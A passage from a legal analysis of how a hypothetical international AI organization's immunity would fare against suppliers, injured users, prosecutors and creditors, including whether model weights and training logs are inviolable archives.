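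Six of the twelve guidelines deal with private parties. Fife (2026) explained the compromises behind them in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*. Some members wanted to say states "shall" respect immunity, while others preferred "should" because guidelines are only recommendations. They settled on "is to be respected". They also removed "jurisdictional" so the guideline would cover the seizure of property as well as lawsuits.

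In return, organizations are to provide appropriate ways of settling disputes and ensure access to justice. This duty is broader than section 29 of the UN immunities convention, which is limited to private-law disputes. Claimants should have access to a court or to a reasonable alternative, such as arbitration or an administrative tribunal. The alternative must be effective and must not deny justice. Any procedure that works like a court must also meet rule-of-law and human rights requirements.

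The guidelines would be more useful to someone designing an AI organization than to someone suing one. Fife stressed that the drafters did not mean to imply a duty to waive immunity or open national courts. Depending on the circumstances, even an ombudsman could count as a reasonable alternative. The guidelines also leave open what a national judge should do when an organization provides no alternative, the question on which the Srebrenica relatives lost.

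### Courts in China

The World AI Cooperation Organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai, where neither the US commercial exception nor the European human-rights test applies. China's Foreign State Immunity Law, in force since January 2024, lets Chinese courts hear some commercial claims against foreign states. Judges must consider both the nature and the purpose of the act, which makes the test less favorable to claimants than the American one. The law applies to states, and China does not appear to have a general statute like the US Immunities Act that extends the same treatment to international organizations.

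The organization's position would therefore depend mainly on its founding agreement and any agreement it makes with China as its host. A supplier could also face a procedural obstacle, because in 2007 the Supreme People's Court instructed lower courts to obtain its approval before accepting civil cases against defendants with immunity in China. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, so a claimant would have no obvious treaty basis for demanding an alternative remedy. A supplier of chips or power would be wise to insist on arbitration and an express waiver of immunity before delivering anything.

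### The electricity claim in Geneva

Suppose the example body owed its supplier the $40 million for power used in Geneva. If its agreement with Switzerland granted immunity from every form of legal process, the supplier could not overcome that immunity by showing that companies also buy electricity. The judge would look for another way to settle the dispute.

In a 1999 case about the Arab League, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that the league had absolute immunity only as long as a procedure existed for settling disputes with private parties. In 2004 it upheld another organization's immunity, but only after finding that the available remedies were adequate. If the supply contract contained an ordinary arbitration clause, the Geneva court would probably dismiss the lawsuit and leave the supplier to arbitrate. If the example body had promised a procedure and never created one, the supplier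 would have a good argument that the court should hear the case.

The supplier would have an easier argument about immunity in Virginia, where buying electricity is commercial and it doesn't matter whether an alternative exists. But the electricity was delivered and used in Switzerland, so the supplier would need a link with the United States. A contract that required payment into an American bank account might be enough. The US Supreme Court held in 1992 that Argentina's failure to make bond payments due in New York had a direct effect in the United States.

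The supplier's best plan may be to win an arbitration award in Geneva and then ask a US court to enforce it against the example body's chips in Virginia. If the body had only restrictive immunity in US courts, a confirmed award would probably let the supplier pursue chips that serve paying customers, even though those chips had nothing to do with the dispute.

### An injured user in the European Union

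A user in Belgium who took a dangerous dose of medicine on the model's advice would have little reason to sue in Virginia, even though American juries can award far more money. The injury happened abroad, and the Gujarat claims failed for that reason. The user also could not argue there that the example body had offered no other remedy, because US courts held in the Haiti cholera litigation that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it had provided a remedy.

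That argument could decide the case in a Brussels court. The judge would first check whether Belgium was a member of the example body. If Belgium had never joined or granted the body immunity in some other way, the body would have to rely on unwritten international law, and Reinisch notes that lawyers disagree about whether such law gives organizations any immunity. If Belgium was a member, the judge would read the charter and then look at what the body offered injured users.

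A complaints form handled by the body's own staff should not be enough to preserve immunity under *Siedler*, although the 2005 ombudsman decision shows that a Belgian judge might accept something only slightly better. An independent claims tribunal with public hearings and the power to award compensation would probably be enough. The user would get a hearing, but before the organization's tribunal and under its rules on damages.

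A US family would not face this obstacle, because once the commercial exception applies, a good claims tribunal does not restore immunity. The Belgian user could avoid much of the American argument over which conduct is the core of the claim, but success would depend on how carefully the judge examined the alternative to court. The same user would be less likely to win in the Netherlands, where the Srebrenica and NATO rulings make it riskier to argue that immunity should be denied because no independent tribunal is available.

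## Subpoenas, searches and whether model weights are archives

A claimant who wins the right to sue may still not get the evidence. The bereaved family would want the example body's training logs and perhaps the model itself. The grand jury also wants the logs, although it isn't suing anyone. In the United States, their chances of getting this evidence depend largely on two sentences in the U.S. Code. One protects an organization's property from search and confiscation "wherever located and by whomsoever held", and the other makes its archives "inviolable".

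Unlike the rule on lawsuits, neither sentence ties the protection to that of foreign governments. In the *Jam* opinion published by FindLaw, Chief Justice Roberts cited the rule on searches as an example of a protection defined "in a static way". He did not discuss archives, but the protection that "inviolable" gives them is just as fixed. An organization that has to defend a commercial lawsuit may therefore still be able to withhold its logs and weights from the plaintiff.

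Presidents have also treated the protections as separate. When President Reagan designated INTERPOL in 1983, he withheld the protection for property and archives, which President Obama granted in 2009. Between those years, INTERPOL could claim immunity from lawsuits in the United States, but the Act did not make its files there inviolable.

### Discovery in a civil lawsuit

Once a US lawsuit goes ahead, each side can normally demand the other's relevant documents through discovery. A plaintiff suing the example body would cite a 2014 case in which the Supreme Court let a bondholder seek information about Argentina's assets around the world. Argentina had waived its immunity from suit, and the Court refused to add an immunity from discovery that Congress had not written into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. But the Immunities Act does have a rule about archives, so following the text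 in the same way helps the organization.

The plaintiff could also argue that Congress cannot have meant to allow lawsuits while shielding the evidence from discovery. That argument would be stronger if Congress had planned for such lawsuits, but in 1945 organizations had almost complete immunity and would rarely have faced discovery.

If "archives" keeps its 1945 meaning, *Rex v. Rose*, a 1946 Canadian spy case, gives the organization some support. The judge said that courts must presume embassy documents to be beyond their jurisdiction, but he admitted papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy, partly because a state may protect its own security.

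The organization seems to have the better reading, but relying on it may weaken its case. Suppose the example body disputed the commercial exception by saying that a model was running in Geneva on the day in question, but withheld the server records. The body would bear the burden of proof, so a judge could find its claim unproven. The judge might also refuse to let it use a few favorable records while withholding the rest.

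A court could order an organization to provide information without ordering it to hand over files. After a creditor won against the International Tin Council, an English judge ordered the council to disclose its assets, and the Court of Appeal affirmed the decision, as ICLR's *Maclaine Watson & Co Ltd v International Tin Council (No 2)* records. Such an order requires a new statement from the organization but no access to its existing files. A US judge might similarly ask the example body to state in writing which version of a model answered the user.

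### The World Bank's investigation files

Under the World Bank's charter, its archives "shall be inviolable", a phrase also used in the Immunities Act. The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted the charter's wording in *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016). The bank had investigated allegations that representatives of the engineering company SNC-Lavalin planned to bribe officials in Bangladesh over a $2.9 billion bridge. It gave some of its findings to the Canadian police, who used them to obtain wiretaps and then charged four people.

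The accused wanted to challenge the wiretaps, and a trial judge ordered two senior World Bank investigators to appear and produce documents. The judge reasoned that the bank could not hand over some papers and withhold other relevant ones. The Supreme Court set the order aside. It held that "archives" means the entire collection of stored documents and that "inviolable" protects them from compelled production as well as from search and seizure. It also found that the accused had not shown that the documents were relevant, so they would have lost even without the immunity.

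The court added that the bank could not waive this protection, either expressly or by its conduct. It also held that a copy sent to an outsider is no longer part of the archives, so the bank may give out copies without having to disclose more. An AI organization that had promised in a contract to open its logs to auditors might cite this ruling to resist a court order enforcing the promise. That risk would be smaller if the auditors received copies as the work went along.

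In *Does the Inviolability of Archives Lead to a Catch-22 Situation?*, Kaiser (2017) points out that the ruling could defeat the prosecutions that the bank wants to help. If the accused can convincingly argue that the withheld files would help them, there may be reasonable doubt. Kaiser, who works for the European Central Bank (ECB), still opposes letting national courts narrow the protection. She argues that organizations would stop sharing evidence if sharing one document exposed all the others, and wants the organizations themselves to use the privilege reasonably. She is probably right about the incentive, but her solution leaves an accused person dependent on the goodwill of the organization that reported them.

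The prosecution failed anyway, for a different reason. In 2017 the trial judge threw out the wiretap evidence because the tips behind it were too weak, and acquitted the three people still on trial.

Canadian rulings do not bind US courts, but *Wallace* is the best available guide to what a US court might do with an AI organization's files. It interprets nearly identical words, and one of the decisions it cites on "inviolable" is by a US appeals court in a 1997 case involving Taiwan.

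### European Central Bank files in Slovenia

*Wallace* concerned documents that the organization itself held, whereas the EU's Court of Justice considered files held in someone else's building in *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020). Slovenian police were investigating staff of the central bank, including its governor, over the restructuring of a commercial bank. On 6 July 2016 they searched the central bank and took the governor's entire email account and all his electronic documents from 2012 to 2014.

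The ECB protested the same day. The governor sat on its governing council, so his files were bound to include ECB business. The ECB later proposed that the two sides agree on how to identify its documents, but the prosecutor called this interference in the investigation. He had the police set aside papers the ECB had formally issued and emails it had sent to the central bank, and offered to let the ECB comment on those. The police read everything else. The European Commission eventually took Slovenia to court and won.

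Protocol No 7, the EU's immunity protocol, does not define archives, so the court took a definition from an EU regulation on historical records. Under that definition, archives are documents of any date and type, in any medium, that EU bodies or their staff produce or receive in the course of their duties and that relate to the EU's work. Zieliński describes the definition as very broad in *Inviolability of the archives of the European Central Bank*.

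Slovenia argued that a document loses its protection once an organization passes it to a third party. The court held that the national central banks are not third parties, because they and the ECB run a single system. It also found a violation even though the Commission could not identify any protected document among those seized. The court reasoned that the police had taken so much material from someone with the governor's duties that some of it must have belonged to the ECB's archives.

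According to the press summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020), investigators can lawfully seek documents by asking the EU institution to release them, with conditions if necessary. If it refuses, they can ask the EU courts to order access. Most international organizations have no court above them that could give such an order, and the example body would not have one unless its members created it. The court also stressed that its definition of archives belongs to EU law, so a judge in Geneva or Virginia could follow or ignore it.

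### Whether weights, training data and logs qualify

Training logs are the easiest case because almost any definition of archives would include a record of what engineers did, when they did it and what happened. The logs should count even though the US developer wrote them, at least under the EU definition, which covers documents an organization receives.

Training data is a little harder because much of it is other people's published work. The author in the copyright suit needs proof that the developer copied her novel into the training set, and the organization's record of what the set contains is confidential even if every book in it has been published. A court would probably treat the collection as part of the archives, and the author would have to look for proof elsewhere.

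Weights are the difficult case. The organization would argue that they are stored information and that the medium does not matter. In *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), the UK Supreme Court quoted the diplomatic law scholar Eileen Denza, who thinks the protection for embassy archives covers "all physical items storing information". Weights can also contain passages memorized from confidential training data. The 1963 treaty on consulates lists ciphers and codes among a consulate's archives. The organization would add that a member state could damage its independence far more by taking its weights than by reading its memos.

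A claimant would answer that archives are protected so that people can communicate and keep records in confidence. A file of weights is a working part of a product, closer to a factory's machinery than to its office papers, and nobody reads it to learn what the organization decided. If every digital file were an archive, a software business run by an international organization could be sued for its commercial activity but would hardly ever have to disclose the software. In the European Space Agency case in New Jersey, for example, the supplier could have sued over the agency's use of its programs but might never have been allowed to examine the agency's copies.

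The two categories can overlap, as with a server that stores records. Raab-Gray and Marelli report that the legal scholars Reinisch and Burci would limit property to things and rights that someone can own, including intellectual property. Raab-Gray and Marelli prefer a test of control, partly because the law on owning data is unsettled. Under either test, the example body should be able to claim the weights as property if the developer gave it both the files and the rights to them.

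A US court should probably treat weights as property and the records about them as archives. The Immunities Act covers property in a separate sentence that gives weaker protection, and a model that an organization sells to the public fits naturally there. But the question is close, and a judge impressed by the breadth of *Wallace* could easily decide that weights are archives too. In Luxembourg, weights held by the Red Cross would be archives because its agreement gives that status to all the organization's data.

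Whether weights are archives or only property matters most in discovery. If they are only property, nobody may search or confiscate them, but an order to produce them, or to let an expert test them in a secure room, is arguably neither a search nor a confiscation. The organization could cite *Boyd v. United States* (1886), in which the Supreme Court treated forced production of private papers as a kind of search. The Court had moved away from that idea by 1946, so the argument is weak unless a judge gives "search" the widest meaning it had in 1945.

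Whether weights count as archives also matters to creditors. Lawyers don't usually call taking property to pay a judgment confiscation, so a supplier might be able to seize weights used in a commercial activity, unless they were inviolable archives.

Many plaintiffs, though, would only need to use the model. The family's expert could buy access like any other customer and ask it the same questions. This would fail mainly if the organization had changed or withdrawn the version the user talked to.

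### Copies left with the developer or sent to members

The Tin Council's collapse in the 1980s produced the leading English case on papers that have left an organization. Private companies suing each other wanted to use council documents as evidence, and the council objected. In *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, decided in December 1987, Lord Bridge rejected the argument that inviolability restrains only the government. Courts must also stop a thief, or anyone who got the papers from the thief, from using them as evidence. The House of Lords limited this to recipients who knew that nobody had authorized the disclosure.

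The principle did little to help the council, because its staff had supplied the disputed documents with its authority. The Lords also held that papers the council had sent to its member governments were no longer part of its archives, because the council was legally separate from its members.

These rulings make the developer's retained copy the weakest point in the example body's protection. The developer had the logs and weights first, and if it kept copies for its own use, those copies are its own documents. Neither *Wallace* nor the Tin Council case gives an organization any power over them.

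In *Bancoult*, Lord Sumption held that a document belongs to an embassy's archives if the embassy controls it, either directly or through the terms on which it handed the document over. A transfer contract that made the developer only a custodian, forbidden to open or copy the files without the international body's permission, might therefore bring the developer's copy within the body's archives. A court would doubt that the developer was only a custodian if it went on using the same files for its next model.

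Courts could disagree about whether copies of model weights held by member states are protected. Under the Tin Council ruling, weights sent to a national laboratory would lose the organization's protection, although state immunity might cover the laboratory. Under the Slovenian ruling, the weights could keep that protection if the laboratories and the organization worked as one system. An AI body could plausibly argue this if it trained models jointly across several national data centers, but not if it only sent finished models to its members.

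### Copies in a rented cloud

The example body's files on its 20,000 rented chips should keep their protection. Buchan and Tsagourias, two legal scholars whom Raab-Gray and Marelli cite, say that an organization controls data if it can access, change, delete and transfer them, even if others also have access. An ordinary cloud contract gives the customer that control.

A US prosecutor could point out that the Immunities Act includes the phrase "wherever located and by whomsoever held" in its sentence about property but not in the one about archives. The EU protocol's archives clause is equally short, and the Court of Justice still applied it to files outside EU buildings. The court reasoned in part that the archives clause would otherwise add nothing to the clause on premises. That reasoning does not apply to the Immunities Act, which has no clause on premises. The property sentence would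 usually stop a search of the cloud copy anyway.

However, the cloud company's invoices, electricity readings and records of which machines it rented out are its own business records. They could show that a large training run took place in a certain month without revealing anything stored on the chips.

### Leaked weights

Leaks raise a different problem because the organization may have permanently lost control of the material. *Bancoult* concerned a US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks had obtained and newspapers had published. The cable described a 2009 meeting in London about a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands. Britain had removed the islanders in the 1970s, and one of their leaders said the cable showed that the reserve's real purpose was to stop them from returning.

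The court unanimously held that the cable could be used as evidence. Lord Mance reasoned that the leaked copy had probably come from the State Department or another recipient, so it was not shown to be part of the London embassy's archive. He also reasoned that the cable had lost its inviolability because it had become so widely available through a leak in which the islanders had played no part. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lady Hale would give more weight to restrictions a sender places on a document, such as a confidentiality marking, but she agreed on the result because the cable had passed through so many hands.

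If someone posted the example body's weights online and thousands of people downloaded them, an English court would probably let the family's expert test a downloaded copy. It would probably refuse if a departing engineer had secretly given the only outside copy to the family's lawyer. Cases between these are uncertain, such as when a few hundred people on a private forum have the file but the public does not. Lord Mance said only that the answer depends on the extent and circumstances of the leak.

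US courts might be more willing to admit leaked material. The scholar F. A. Mann argued that inviolability means only freedom from official interference, so a court may use papers that the government did nothing to obtain. English judges have rejected his view, but their decisions do not bind US courts. Even a public leak would affect only the protection of what leaked, and logs still on the organization's servers would remain inviolable.

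### Halkbank and criminal process

The commercial exception is part of the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which does not apply to criminal prosecutions, as the Supreme Court made clear in 2023. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (2023), the United States charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, in 2019 over alleged sanctions evasion, money laundering and bank fraud. The Court held that the Act gave the bank no immunity. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court decides Halkbank* (2023) notes that the Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider immunity under the common law, which judges develop without a statute.

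In October 2024 the Second Circuit held that the common law did not protect the bank either, citing the government's decision to prosecute and the commercial nature of the bank's conduct. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, but no trial followed. *US Department of Justice formally moves to drop Halkbank case* (Cohen and Ward, 2026) reported that the two sides agreed in March 2026 to end the case. The court approved the dismissal on June 17, according to the bank's statement in *US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank* (Hürriyet Daily News).

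The Immunities Act gives an organization the same immunity from "every form of judicial process" as foreign governments. After *Halkbank*, that probably means common-law immunity in criminal matters, where courts pay close attention to the executive's opinion. Because the executive also runs the prosecution, an organization that relied only on this part of the Act would be asking a judge to reject the view of the branch prosecuting it.

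The D.C. Circuit took a similar approach to a grand jury subpoena in 2019, before *Halkbank*. It ordered an unnamed company owned by a foreign state to comply, reasoning that even if the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act applied, so did its commercial exception. But unlike a state-owned company, an organization that the president has designated has a statute making its archives inviolable, and nothing in *Halkbank* weakens that statute.

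The bar on search warrants is the clearest, because the Immunities Act's protection from search has no exception for crime or emergencies. Agents would need the example body's express consent to search its 60,000 chips. Agents with a warrant for another customer of the same cloud company would be wise to separate out the body's files before reading anything, which the Slovenian police failed to do.

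National security might be an exception. The court in *Rex v. Rose* admitted the stolen embassy papers in a spying case, and Lord Mance left open an exception for "extraordinary circumstances" of that kind, although he called *Rose* controversial. A government that believed an AI organization was helping an enemy build weapons would argue for this exception.

### Congressional subpoenas

Congress can demand documents for its own investigations without going through a court. An organization may have trouble using its immunity from "judicial process" to resist, because a committee's subpoena is arguably not judicial. The sentence protecting archives is not limited to judicial process.

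The issue came up in 2005, when Paul Volcker, the former head of the Federal Reserve, was leading an inquiry into corruption in the UN's oil-for-food program for Iraq. Robert Parton, a senior investigator on the inquiry, resigned and took papers with him. He gave documents to the House International Relations Committee after it subpoenaed him, and two other congressional panels then issued their own subpoenas. The UN sued Parton in Washington, and in May a federal judge, Ricardo Urbina, temporarily barred him from handing over more.

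The UN sued Parton rather than the committees because the Constitution largely prevents courts from interfering with congressional investigations. The dispute does not seem to have produced a final ruling on whether the inviolability of archives overrides a congressional subpoena, so it is weak evidence for either side. It does suggest that an organization has to act very fast, because the UN had no obvious way to get the copies back once the House committee had them.

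If an engineer left the example body with a drive full of training logs, the body could ask a court to stop the engineer from giving the drive to Congress. It would have a good argument that the logs were still its archives, since nobody had authorized the engineer to take them. But Congress could threaten to change the Immunities Act or withhold the US contribution, and either threat might persuade the body to cooperate.

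### The grand jury's request for the training logs

The grand jury in the fourth claim wants training logs that the example body received from the developer. The body can probably refuse if the president has validly designated it and has not withheld the protection for archives. It now holds the logs as its own records, and *Halkbank* does not affect the archives rule. This answer rests on statutory text and foreign cases, so a prosecutor would have reason to test it in court.

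Subpoenaing the developer would be quicker. If the developer kept copies of the logs for its own purposes, those copies were never part of the body's archives, and the prosecutor could obtain them without arguing about immunity. The body's refusal would matter only if the developer had deleted its copies, or if the prosecutor wanted notes that the body's staff had added after the transfer. A developer that deleted its copies after learning of the investigation could itself face charges of obstructing justice.

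The prosecutor could also ask the body to cooperate. Under *Wallace*, the body could supply a copy of the relevant logs without exposing the rest of its files. No US court has to follow that Canadian ruling, so the body would want the Justice Department to agree in writing that the other files would stay protected. The defense might then demand other logs the body had withheld, and the prosecution would face the difficulty that Kaiser described.

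If the body still refused, the president could limit its protection by order, which the Immunities Act allows in light of an organization's functions. Reagan's order for INTERPOL shows that a president can leave out the archives rule. Withdrawing the rule during an investigation would be more contentious, and would not remove any separate protection under a self-executing treaty. The other 11 members would also learn that their shared records were inviolable in Virginia only as long as the US president agreed.

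## Assets that arrive with lawsuits, liens or expropriation claims attached

The author's lawsuit and the lender's lien both existed before the example body received the assets. A transfer doesn't normally cancel these rights, but nobody may be able to enforce them against the new owner. The closest precedent concerns money that Argentina deposited with an international bank in Basel.

### Argentina's reserves in Basel

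Argentina stopped paying its bonds in 2001. NML Capital and EM Limited, two investment funds based in the Cayman Islands, held some of the defaulted bonds and won judgments in New York. Starting in the autumn of 2005, Argentina's central bank moved more than $2 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization that takes deposits from central banks. According to Letters Blogatory's *Cases of the Day*, the central bank wanted to support the peso and to move reserves to "more protective jurisdictions" in case creditors tried to seize them.

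In November 2009 a Basel judge granted the funds two orders freezing whatever Argentina or its central bank held at the BIS, to secure claims of about 291 million and 741 million Swiss francs. The BIS objected that, under its 1987 agreement with Switzerland, nobody may seize deposits entrusted to it without its express prior consent. The funds replied that immunity covers only what an organization needs for its work, and that Argentina was abusing the BIS's immunity to hide money from creditors.

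In an April 2010 ruling published by Kanton Basel-Stadt, the authority that supervises debt collection in Basel saw strong signs of abuse by Argentina and thought that proof of abuse would at least put the immunity in doubt. It still declared the freezing orders void because the funds had not first asked the BIS for consent or gone to the Swiss foreign ministry. It added that if those requests failed, the funds would need a formal legal route.

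The funds appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and lost (*136 III 379*, 2010). The court held that taking central banks' deposits was the purpose of the BIS, and that freezing billions would disrupt its core work. It also held that a national judge must accept an organization's own view of whether someone is abusing its immunity. Only Switzerland and the BIS could take a disagreement over such abuse to arbitration.

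The judges acknowledged that the funds had no independent tribunal to turn to, but still considered the limit on their access to a court proportionate. This was harsher than the Swiss rulings on the Arab League and other organizations, which linked immunity to the existence of another procedure. That may be because the funds' dispute was with one of the BIS's depositors, not the BIS itself.

The funds then asked the foreign ministry to press the BIS for its consent. The ministry refused, and the courts would not hear appeals against the refusal, according to a later Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruling. The funds' final appeal was to the government, the Swiss Federal Council (2012), which rejected it in October 2012, according to MercoPress' *Hedge funds targeting Argentina miss the target* (2012). The funds had failed to seize the deposits, but a New York judge put pressure on Argentina by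 blocking it from paying its other bondholders. A new Argentine government settled and paid the funds in 2016.

Peters (2011), writing in the *Schweizerische Zeitschrift für internationales und europäisches Recht*, thought the court reached the right result for doubtful reasons. She considers "absolute" immunity outdated and prefers functional immunity. The difference could matter a great deal to an AI body. The BIS exists to hold reserves, but a research organization that took in a developer's assets a week before a judgment would find it harder to explain why its tasks required this. Under the court's reasoning, however, a Swiss judge would have to accept the organization's explanation.

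The precedent may be weaker in Virginia than in Geneva, because the BIS agreement expressly protects property that others entrust to the bank, while the US Immunities Act protects an organization's own property. If the developer deposited its weights with the example body but kept ownership of them, the developer's creditors could argue that the weights were still the developer's property and open to seizure.

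Argentina's reserves also had a special protection in the United States, and no comparable rule protects AI chips. The funds tried to seize money that the central bank still had in New York. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2011) held that property a foreign central bank holds for its own account is immune even if the bank is not independent of its government, according to Meyerowitz Communications.

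### The author's pending suit

When a defendant in a US federal court gives away the disputed property, the lawsuit can continue against that defendant. Rule 25(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge substitute the new owner or add it as another defendant, but doesn't require either. The author who is suing should oppose substitution, because it would replace a defendant that has no immunity with the example international body, which may have it. To add the body, she would need an exception to its immunity.

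Her claim for damages over copying before the transfer remains against the developer, which made the copies, even though it has since disposed of the model. An organization that acquires a company's assets does not normally take over the company's debts unless it agrees to or the deal is really a merger or a fraud.

The result should be the same if the member states bought the whole company. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company has the immunity of a state-owned entity only if a state owned it when the lawsuit began, so a developer bought halfway through a case would not become immune under that rule.

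Court orders about the model itself are more vulnerable. In 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs in copyright cases brought by news organizations and authors. A developer under such an order would risk fines if it gave its only copy of the logs to an international organization. If it did so to deprive the plaintiffs of evidence, the judge could also tell the jury to presume that the logs were unfavorable to the developer. The developer can avoid this by keeping a complete copy for its own use, because that copy would not be part of the organization's archives.

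An order to destroy the model would be harder to enforce. The Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies, and the author might prove that the weights contain a copy of her novel. The developer would then have to delete every copy it controlled, but the example body would still have the model and could keep selling access to it.

Injunctions can also bind a successor that knows of the order when it takes over the property. An ordinary company that bought the weights to help the developer avoid deletion could therefore be in contempt of court. The author would have to show that an exception to immunity applied before a judge could treat the example body the same way. The body would also argue that forced deletion amounts to confiscation, from which the Immunities Act protects its property without exception. A court might not agree, since confiscation usually means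 that the state takes the property for itself.

The author may do better to bring a new claim over what the body did after the transfer. The body arguably makes a new infringing copy each time it copies the weights onto another machine in Virginia, and selling access to the model is a commercial activity. The body would be liable for these copies, while the developer would remain liable for the earlier ones. This claim would not work if the body stored the weights in Geneva and never used them in the United States.

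### The lender's chips

Suppose the developer borrowed money to buy the 10,000 chips, gave the lender a lien on them, and then transferred them to the example body. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in some form, a lien normally follows equipment to its new owner unless the lender agreed to release it. Customers who buy goods from a dealer usually take them free of any lien the dealer gave its lender, but an AI developer does not deal in chips, so the body would probably own them subject to the lien.

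The lender may have to act to keep its priority over other creditors. If the new owner is located in a different jurisdiction, the lender usually has one year to make a new public filing there. It should also object if the body plans to ship the chips to Geneva, because Swiss law generally requires a lender to have physical possession of pledged goods.

Keeping a valid lien is easier than enforcing it. As with the electricity supplier, the rules on seizing a foreign government's property probably apply. Section 1609 of title 28 makes such property immune, subject to the exceptions in the sections that follow. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to the immunity from attachment or execution*, the lender would first have to show that the chips were used for a commercial activity in the United States. It would also need one of several further grounds, of which these are the most useful:

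- The organization has waived its immunity from execution.
- The chips are or were used for the commercial activity on which the claim is based.
- The lender has a judgment establishing rights in property that the organization acquired as a gift.
- The lender has a court judgment confirming an arbitration award.

The lender's claim looks fairly good if the chips serve paying customers, because the lender is complaining that the organization keeps and profits from equipment the lender has a right to take. The organization would argue the claim is based on the developer's failure to repay a loan, which was not the organization's activity, but the lender isn't asking the organization to repay the loan.

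The ground for gifts has a matching exception in the law on lawsuits, which covers disputes over rights in donated property in the United States. If the developer donated the chips, the lender could use both provisions and would not have to prove which commercial activity its claim was based on. The example body might therefore be more exposed if it received the chips as a gift than if it bought them.

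None of these grounds helps the lender if the body uses the chips only for noncommercial safety research. The lien would still be valid, but the lender could not foreclose on it. The lender might keep some bargaining power, because a private buyer would hesitate to buy chips with a lien attached, but it would have little if the chips were obsolete by the time the body wanted to sell them.

Even if the chips were commercial, a court could not seize them for the lender before judgment unless the body had explicitly waived its immunity from such measures. After judgment, the lender would have to wait a reasonable period and get another court order. Immunity cases involve years of appeals, which are especially costly for a lender whose collateral loses value every month.

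Congress has dealt with this problem for ships. Since 1988, a lender with a preferred mortgage on a foreign government's ship has been able to have the ship arrested and sold in foreclosure if an exception to immunity from suit applies. The U.S. Code has no similar rule for chips, although a large AI cluster can cost far more than a ship.

A lender can sometimes repossess equipment without going to court if it does so peacefully. Immunity from "judicial process" does not obviously prevent this, but a lender is unlikely to be able to remove 10,000 chips peacefully from a guarded data center. A contractual right to disable the chips remotely would be more useful to the lender. The example body should check for such a clause before it accepts the hardware, because the clause could let a private lender switch off part of the body's computing power.

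The exceptions also include a provision that bars creditors from using court orders to stop an organization designated under the Immunities Act from paying a foreign government. The lender could argue that by protecting those payments specifically, Congress left the organization's other property under the ordinary rules. The organization would reply that Congress wrote the provision in 1976, when most people assumed organizations already had nearly complete immunity. The Supreme Court's approach in *Jam* favors the lender, though the Court did not decide the point.

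### Payments the organization still owes

The developer's other creditors may want to claim the money that the example body pays for the developer's assets. Creditors can normally ask a court to redirect money that a third party owes to their debtor, but a third party with immunity may be able to refuse. In 1993, a Geneva judge attached sums that an unnamed international organization owed to a debtor, including payment for goods the organization had ordered. According to JAAC (1996), a Swiss collection of administrative rulings, the enforcement office annulled the notice of attachment because the organization had not waived its immunity.

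If the example body paid the developer in annual installments, the creditors might therefore have to wait for each payment to reach the developer's own bank account. They would be safer if the body paid the full price at once into an account at an ordinary bank, with instructions to pay known creditors first.

### When creditors can undo a transfer

Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors reverse some transfers or recover the value of the assets. Most US states have adopted a uniform act, while Virginia has older statutes of its own. Under the uniform act, a creditor can show either that the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors, or that the debtor received much less than the assets were worth and was insolvent or became insolvent as a result.

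The insolvency rule doesn't require a bad motive, so it may be the greater danger for a well-meaning developer. Suppose a company facing billions of dollars in copyright claims donated its best model to an international body because it thought no company should own the model. If the company could not then pay its debts, its creditors would have a good argument that the donation was voidable.

To recover anything from the body, the creditors would still have to overcome its immunity. The Basel case is discouraging for them, because the funds never had a chance to prove abuse in a Swiss court. An American judge would at least decide whether an exception applied, without accepting the organization's opinion. But US law has no exception for abuse of immunity as such, so the creditors would have to rely on the commercial nature of a purchase or on the provisions about gifts.

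If the developer went bankrupt, the trustee collecting assets for its creditors might have an extra argument against immunity. The Bankruptcy Code removes the immunity of "governmental units", including foreign states, for several types of claim, among them claims to recover fraudulent transfers that the debtor made in the two years before bankruptcy. The trustee could argue that international organizations have only "the same immunity" as foreign governments, so they lose it in the same cases.

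This follows naturally from *Jam*, though no US court seems to have ruled on it. The trustee would probably have to stay within the two-year period. In *United States v. Miller* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Code did not remove the federal government's immunity from state fraudulent-transfer claims, which can reach further back. A trustee who won would still have to find property that creditors could legally seize.

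### A developer that did not consent

A developer may have a claim of its own if it never agreed to the transfer. A member state might, for example, seize the developer's weights and chips and give them to the example body. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act has an expropriation exception for cases about "rights in property taken in violation of international law". International law generally allows a state to take a foreigner's property only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with compensation.

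The developer would also need to show a link between the property and the United States. Freshfields' *Supreme Court Declines Certiorari in the Jewish Religious Texts Case* (2026) describes two possible links. Either the property is in the United States in connection with a foreign state's commercial activity there, or an agency of that state that does business in the United States owns or operates the property, wherever it is. The same rules apply to property exchanged for the original.

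**Takings from a state's own nationals.** In *Federal Republic of Germany v. Philipp* (2021), the heirs of Jewish art dealers sued over a collection of medieval religious art sold to the Prussian government in 1935. The heirs argued that the Nazis had forced the sale as part of a genocide, and that it therefore violated international law. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the expropriation exception refers to the international law of expropriation, which does not cover a state's taking of property from its own nationals. In April 2026 Congress removed this limit for art that the Nazis took between 1933 and 1945, but it still applies to other property.

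Under this rule, the developer's nationality matters. If France seized a developer's weights, an American developer could use the exception but a French one could not. The French developer might succeed if Germany had taken its property instead.

Many companies fit neither group neatly because an American parent owns a foreign subsidiary. After Venezuela seized 11 drilling rigs in 2010, the D.C. Circuit held that the Venezuelan subsidiary that owned them could not use the exception. It eventually allowed the American parent to sue over the loss of its own shareholder rights. An American AI company that keeps its weights in a foreign subsidiary may therefore still have a claim if the weights are seized, but that claim may be for the value of its shares rather than for the weights.

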